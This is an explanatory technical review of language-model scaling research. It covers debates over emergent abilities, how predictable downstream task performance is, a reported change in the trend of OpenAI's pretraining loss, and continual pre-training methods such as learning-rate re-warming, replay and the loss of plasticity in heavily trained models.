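For example, the sum of two four-digit numbers can have five digits, and exact match requires all of them to be right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, its exact-match score is p^5. The score is 3% when p is 50%, 33% when p is 80%, and 77% when p is 95%. Someone who looked only at exact match would think the model had suddenly learned to add, even though its accuracy on single digits had been rising steadily.

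Caballero and colleagues define emergence much more broadly than Wei and colleagues do, as any scaling behaviour with at least one break. Almost every curve in their paper qualifies, including many gentle bends that Wei and colleagues would not count. Knowing that a curve meets this definition therefore doesn't help much in judging whether anyone could have predicted the change. That depends on how sharp the break is, how much the slope changes and how close the fitted points come to the break. Four-digit addition is one of their extreme cases, with a sharp break and a large change in slope.

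If Wei and colleagues are right, forecasters can't use small models' scores to predict when an ability will appear, because those scores are all no better than guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that a forecaster can extrapolate a continuous metric instead and calculate from it when the exact-match score will rise. On the BNSL account, changing the metric may remove a break or make it more gradual, but some continuous metrics will also have sharp breaks.

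The addition experiments provide some evidence for this last possibility. Caballero and colleagues also plotted the model's performance against the number of training steps, using more than 600 seeds and a fixed training set of 992 sums. They measured performance by cross-entropy, which is continuous because it depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and the fitted curve still had two breaks. This result comes from one tiny model on one task, and breaks over training steps may not carry over to model size, so it doesn't show how common such breaks are in large models.

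Later work gives both sides some support but has not resolved the dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) accepts that continuous metrics turn some of the original jumps into gradual improvement. It also describes a different explanation, in which larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions, which shows up as new abilities on many tasks. On the other side, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) points to studies from 2024 and 2025 in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent".

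*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models and likens them to the abrupt gains in GPT-3. The comparison is weak evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues, because they would also expect abrupt task scores alongside a smooth training loss. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

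Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a stricter usage, in which an ability is emergent only if nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating a scaling law. In that sense, four-digit addition is emergent for a forecaster whose largest training set has 400 examples, but not for one whose largest has 720. This usage fits the practical problem of forecasting best, but it makes emergence depend partly on what the forecaster has measured.

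### How often downstream performance is predictable

How much irregular curves limit forecasts depends partly on how common they are. Lourie, Hu and Cho took 46 downstream tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by the shape of their scaling curves. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse as the models improved, changed direction, was too noisy, had no trend, or showed a "breakthrough", a sudden rise that is difficult to extrapolate.

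Here the horizontal axis is upstream error, measured as loss on held-out text. A task counted as predictable if its results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation. Gadre and colleagues had used

y = ε − k e^(−γx)

where y is the error on the task, x is the upstream loss, and ε, k and γ are constants. The 39% is therefore a success rate for simple curves of this kind. A BNSL can change direction or rise suddenly, so it could describe some of the other 28 tasks, but no formula can extract a forecast from a curve with no trend. All 46 tasks also come from a single earlier study, so the percentage may be quite different for other models and tests.

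Lourie and colleagues also found that the shape of a curve can depend on details of the experiment, a problem that a more flexible formula would not fix. Performance on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in those of another group, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. The second group's results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

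The text used to measure loss also affects which models seem to improve sooner. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when loss was measured on C4 text, but later when it was measured on computer code. A forecaster therefore cannot safely apply the position of a break on one laboratory's curve to another's models, even on a test with the same name. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement techniques may eventually overcome these difficulties.

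### A change of trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It reports the upstream loss, a measure of prediction error, for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki proposed that developers use upstream loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

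At METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures with Tom Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted a line with two straight segments, in which loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The plot resembles a scaling curve with one sharp break, but its horizontal axis is the date on which OpenAI released each model. A trend over time depends on the scaling curve, how fast the company increased its compute and data, and how it changed its methods. The trend can therefore bend sharply even when the scaling curve has no break. Suppose error follows the power law y = 10x^(−0.1), where x is compute. If compute grows by 30% a year, error falls by 2.6% a year. If compute then starts growing tenfold a year, error falls by 21% a year.

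Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not claim to be certain. To test it, someone would need to know how much compute and data each model used and plot the same losses against scale.

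The change may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but notes that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might affect the scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes another change in trend over time, in measures of what models can do. It came as developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute when answering, and models that write out their reasoning. One of the four measures, an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Because training methods changed along with scale, the models before and after the change do not lie on a single scaling curve, and a BNSL fitted to the earlier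 models would have contained no information about the new methods.

Even a good forecast of pretraining loss misses much of a model's ability. Kaplan (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

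## Updating language models without retraining them

Scaling curves usually compare models that each went through a single training run. But developers often want a model they have already trained to learn from a large new dataset. Training a new model on both the old and new data takes more compute than the first run did. Continual pre-training avoids this by training the existing model further on the new data. Gupta and colleagues tried it in 2023 with one small model, and Ibrahim and colleagues followed in 2024 with a second dataset change and a much larger model. Much of their work concerns the learning rate.

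### What the learning rate does

At each training step, the software takes a batch of text, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the prediction error, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. Learning is fast but rough at a high rate, and lowering it lets the model settle and make finer improvements.

Most developers of large language models use a schedule with two parts. During warm-up, the rate rises in a straight line from zero to a peak, usually within the first 0.1% to 0.5% of the steps. It then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of the peak:

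η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

Here η is the learning rate, η_max is the peak, η_min is the final value and s is the fraction of the decay phase completed. With a peak of 3 × 10^(−4) and a final value of 3 × 10^(−5), the rate halfway through the decay is 1.65 × 10^(−4). Because s depends on the length of the run, the developer has to choose that length in advance.

A model that has finished such a schedule adapts slowly to new data, because its steps at the final rate are about a tenth as large as at the peak. Raising the rate again speeds up learning, but the larger steps disturb parameters that the model's predictions on the old data depend on. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

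### The 2023 experiments

Gupta and colleagues started from Pythia 410M, an openly available model with 410 million parameters that had been trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection. They trained it further on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources with many duplicates removed. They mixed in no data from the Pile and tracked the loss on held-out text from both collections.

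The length of the warm-up made almost no difference, although they had expected a longer one to smooth the transition. After 50 billion tokens, models with warm-ups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the new data had similar losses on both collections. Skipping warm-up caused a sharp spike in the loss at the start, with no lasting effect.

The peak learning rate mattered more. Gupta and colleagues tried the original peak of 3 × 10^(−4), half that and double that. Higher peaks gave a lower final loss on the new data, SlimPajama, and a higher one on the old data, the Pile, so a developer can adjust the peak to balance performance on the two.

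All three re-warmed models did better on SlimPajama than a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone. They had already trained on 300 billion other tokens, so this shows that the existing model was worth keeping, but not that updating it is as good as retraining on both collections. A model whose learning rate stayed constant did best for the first 100 billion tokens, but after 200 billion even the model trained from scratch had overtaken it. Re-warming therefore helps only if there is enough new data to make up for the damage it does at first.

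Some of that damage occurs even without new data. When Gupta and colleagues re-warmed Pythia and continued training it on the Pile, its loss on the Pile still rose and had not recovered after 50 billion tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues later measured the same effect with their own model. At the original peak learning rate, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.1 when the data stayed the same and by up to 0.35 when it changed to SlimPajama. Doubling the peak rate raised these maximums to 0.2 and 0.45.

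### Re-warming, re-decaying and replay

The 2024 recipe is to re-warm the learning rate to about its original peak, re-decay it over the new run, and replay some of the old data throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it by taking models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and training them further on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text, which was a much bigger change of dataset.

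Ibrahim and colleagues used compute-equivalent replay, in which every replayed token takes the place of a new one, so that replay would not look better just because it added training. If the new dataset has 100 billion tokens, an update with 5% replay uses 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. This takes the same amount of computation as an update without replay, which uses all 100 billion new tokens.

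The table shows the final losses of the German models, which all have 405 million parameters. Before the update, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Share of replay | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
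| Retrained on both datasets | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Replaying 1%, or 2 billion tokens of the Pile, removed about half of the forgetting and barely affected performance on German. Further increases helped less and less on the Pile and hurt German performance more. For the main comparison with retraining, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 25% replay for German and 5% for SlimPajama, because larger shares would have reduced the number of new tokens with little improvement in the average.

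| Average loss on old and new data | Update without replay | Update with replay | Retraining on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile to SlimPajama, 405 million parameters | 2.47 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Pile to German, 405 million parameters | 2.34 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Pile to SlimPajama, 10 billion parameters | 1.99 | 1.89 | 1.87 |

Updating the model on SlimPajama took 300 billion tokens, while retraining took 600 billion. For German, updating took 200 billion and retraining took 500 billion. The savings would grow if developers could repeat the method. If the datasets were all the same size, retraining after each of four additions would take 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 datasets' worth of training, while four updates would take four.

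In all three comparisons, however, the updated model was better than the retrained one on the new data and worse on the old, a difference that the averages hide. At 10 billion parameters, its loss was 2.00 on SlimPajama, against 2.02 for the retrained model, and 1.79 on the Pile, against 1.72. A developer who cares more about the old data would need to use more replay or accept some forgetting.

Models with similar average loss can also differ in ability. Across a set of English tests, the updated 10-billion-parameter model averaged 47.7% and the retrained one 48.0%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the updated model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data caused this gap. They trained each model only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

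The main experiments also test the recipe on only one change of dataset each, except for one test on three similar portions of SlimPajama. When the researchers divided SlimPajama by type of source and trained on one type after another, the results were poor, and they advise mixing sources where possible. They tested the 10-billion-parameter model only on the move to SlimPajama, so the recipe is untested at that size on a change of language.

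The German models also used a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) built only from the Pile. It probably cuts German words into short pieces that are often easy to predict, which would help explain why the German losses are so low. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the tokenizer could become the main obstacle for data even less like the Pile.

### Schedules with no fixed end

Since re-warming does some damage by itself, Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for a schedule that would avoid it. They adapted "infinite" learning-rate schedules from earlier work on image models. Such a schedule has four phases:

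1. The rate warms up to its peak, once, at the start of the first dataset.
2. It cools down to an intermediate value.
3. It stays at that value for as long as new data keeps arriving.
4. When the developer wants a finished model, the rate falls quickly to its minimum.

The developer saves a copy of the model before the last phase of training, while the learning rate is still fairly high. Users get the finished version, and the next update starts from the saved copy. The developer doesn't have to raise the learning rate again or decide in advance how long training will last.

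In a single run on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, two versions of this schedule reached about the same loss as cosine decay. Ibrahim and colleagues then split the collection into three 100-billion-token portions and trained on them in turn. The infinite schedules again did about as well as repeated cosine decay, with negligible forgetting between portions. This test was easy because all three portions came from the same mixture of text. The researchers note that over a long enough period, the schedule is effectively a constant learning rate, which did worse than re-warming and re-decaying in their other experiments.

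*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025), also from Mila and two Montreal universities, reports a harder test, in which a 570-million-parameter model trained on web text, then computer code, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. The infinite schedule retained more knowledge than repeated cosine decay and gave better results on language tests. It also outperformed repeated cosine decay on image models.

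### Larger models and later research

The largest application that Ibrahim and colleagues cite comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They say DeepSeek took a copy of its DeepSeek-V2 model from before the learning rate had decayed, then trained it on 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay and a final decay. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that the resulting model was much better than DeepSeek-V2 at coding and mathematics, and comparable on general language tasks. This is evidence of limited forgetting at large scale, but it does not show that the update matched full retraining, because the comparison is with the starting model.

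Ibrahim and colleagues kept total compute fixed, which leaves open whether replay is worth extra compute. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, including Rish, studied this question in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Their models saw every new token, and the replayed data was added to that. If a quarter of each batch is old data, training takes 1/0.75, or 1.33, times as much compute, and if half is old, it takes twice as much.

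Abbes and colleagues found that 25% replay was a better use of extra compute than a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50% was not. They also added Reptile, a correction that takes little compute. Every 500 batches, it keeps a tenth of the change in the parameters and undoes the rest, which in theory favours changes that help on many batches. Combining Reptile with replay reduced forgetting further. With both methods and 25% replay, the 6-billion-parameter model averaged 76.8% on three language tests, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on all three languages together.

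Other researchers have tried to predict how an update will go. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the loss at any step of the second stage:

L = L₀ + A S^(−α) − C₁R₁ − C₂R₂ + B(1 − (1 + E S₂)^(−β))

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and S₂ is the part of that sum from the second stage. The first two terms are a power law with a floor, as in M2, but with S in place of the amount of data. R₁ and R₂ measure how far the learning rate has fallen in each stage, and a fall lowers the loss. The last term is the effect of changing the dataset. It starts at zero and levels off at B, which is positive for the loss on old data and has to be negative for the loss on new data, since training on new data improves predictions there. The other letters are constants to estimate.

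Wang and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and used it to predict loss curves under schedules they had left out of the fit. Models whose learning rate had not fully decayed before the update reached a lower loss on the new data, with or without re-warming, so they recommend that developers release such a version alongside the finished one. They also found that if the first stage was long enough, or the new data different enough, no amount of further training would return the loss on the old data to its starting level. Replay slows the rise in that loss, but for most published models, outsiders don't know the original data or schedule and have to estimate them.

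### Heavily trained models gain less from a second stage

In Wang and colleagues' formula, the change-of-dataset term does not depend on how long the first stage lasted. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the length of the first stage does affect how much a model gains from the second. They did more than 450 training runs with models of up to 1 billion parameters, varying the number of tokens in the first stage, D₁, and in the second, D₂. Their formula for the loss on the new data is

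L = A D₁^(−α₁) D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

With D₁ fixed, this is a power law in D₂ with a floor. A longer first stage lowers the starting loss through the factor D₁^(−α₁), but it moves the exponent on D₂ closer to zero. If, for illustration, α₂ is 0.39 and α₃ is 0.01, the exponent is −0.16 after a first stage of 10 billion tokens, and ten times as much second-stage data reduces the loss above the floor by 31%. After a first stage of a trillion tokens, the exponent is −0.11, and the same increase reduces it by 23%.

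The formula fitted better than three alternatives for both code and mathematics. It also fitted best when Liew and Kato used 25% replay and when they started from a model whose learning rate had not decayed, so neither technique removes the effect.

Rearranging the formula gives D₁ a total exponent of −α₁ + α₃ log D₂. Once D₂ is large enough to make this exponent positive, a longer first stage would make the final model worse. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in models they enlarged between the two stages, but noise made their longest runs inconclusive, so the crossover is still only a prediction. The slower improvement is well supported.

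Fine-tuning, which uses much less data than continual pre-training, provides related evidence. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions it was up to 3% worse. The two versions had different learning rates, which could have affected the result, so the researchers also trained much smaller models with the rate always decayed to zero. They again found that longer pre-training could leave a model worse after fine-tuning. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters also harmed models more if they had been trained for longer. They did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

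A model loses plasticity when it becomes worse at learning new things, which is different from forgetting old ones. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. All the models, which ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The smallest ones declined from the start, while the others first improved or held steady.

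Larger models trained for longer before declining. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.83, so a model twice the size could train on about 1.8 times as many tokens first. Extrapolating this power law puts the start of the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These figures are consistent with what Springer and colleagues saw in OLMo, but the 7-billion-parameter model is more than 20 times larger than any in the fit. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity on a fixed mixture of the eight languages, so sudden changes of data are not the only cause.

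Gupta and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2023. They took three checkpoints of Pythia 410M from different points in its training on the Pile, raised the learning rate again, and trained each on SlimPajama. The last checkpoint reached the lowest loss on both datasets, and they concluded that pre-training had not reduced the model's plasticity.

Their result fits Liew and Kato's formula, because the latest version starts with a lower loss and stays ahead until any crossover, even if it improves more slowly. Choosing the latest version was reasonable, but its lower loss does not show that it had kept all its ability to learn. Pythia may also have had too little training for that ability to decline. It has about 300 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. The power law from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predicts that the decline starts at around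 660 billion tokens for a model of that size, and Pythia had trained on 300 billion.

This is a problem for forecasts that treat all training compute as interchangeable. The seven German models in the earlier table have the same number of parameters and each trained on 500 billion tokens across both stages, so they used about the same total compute. Their average losses range from 1.73 to 2.34, but a BNSL with total compute on its horizontal axis would predict the same loss for all seven.

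Forecasts can also err by ignoring the length of the first stage. A forecaster who measures how much lightly trained models gain from a second stage, then applies the result to a heavily trained model, will be too optimistic, because each additional token improves the heavily trained model less. Correcting for this requires the token count for each stage, the share of replay and the learning-rate schedule, which developers often do not publish.
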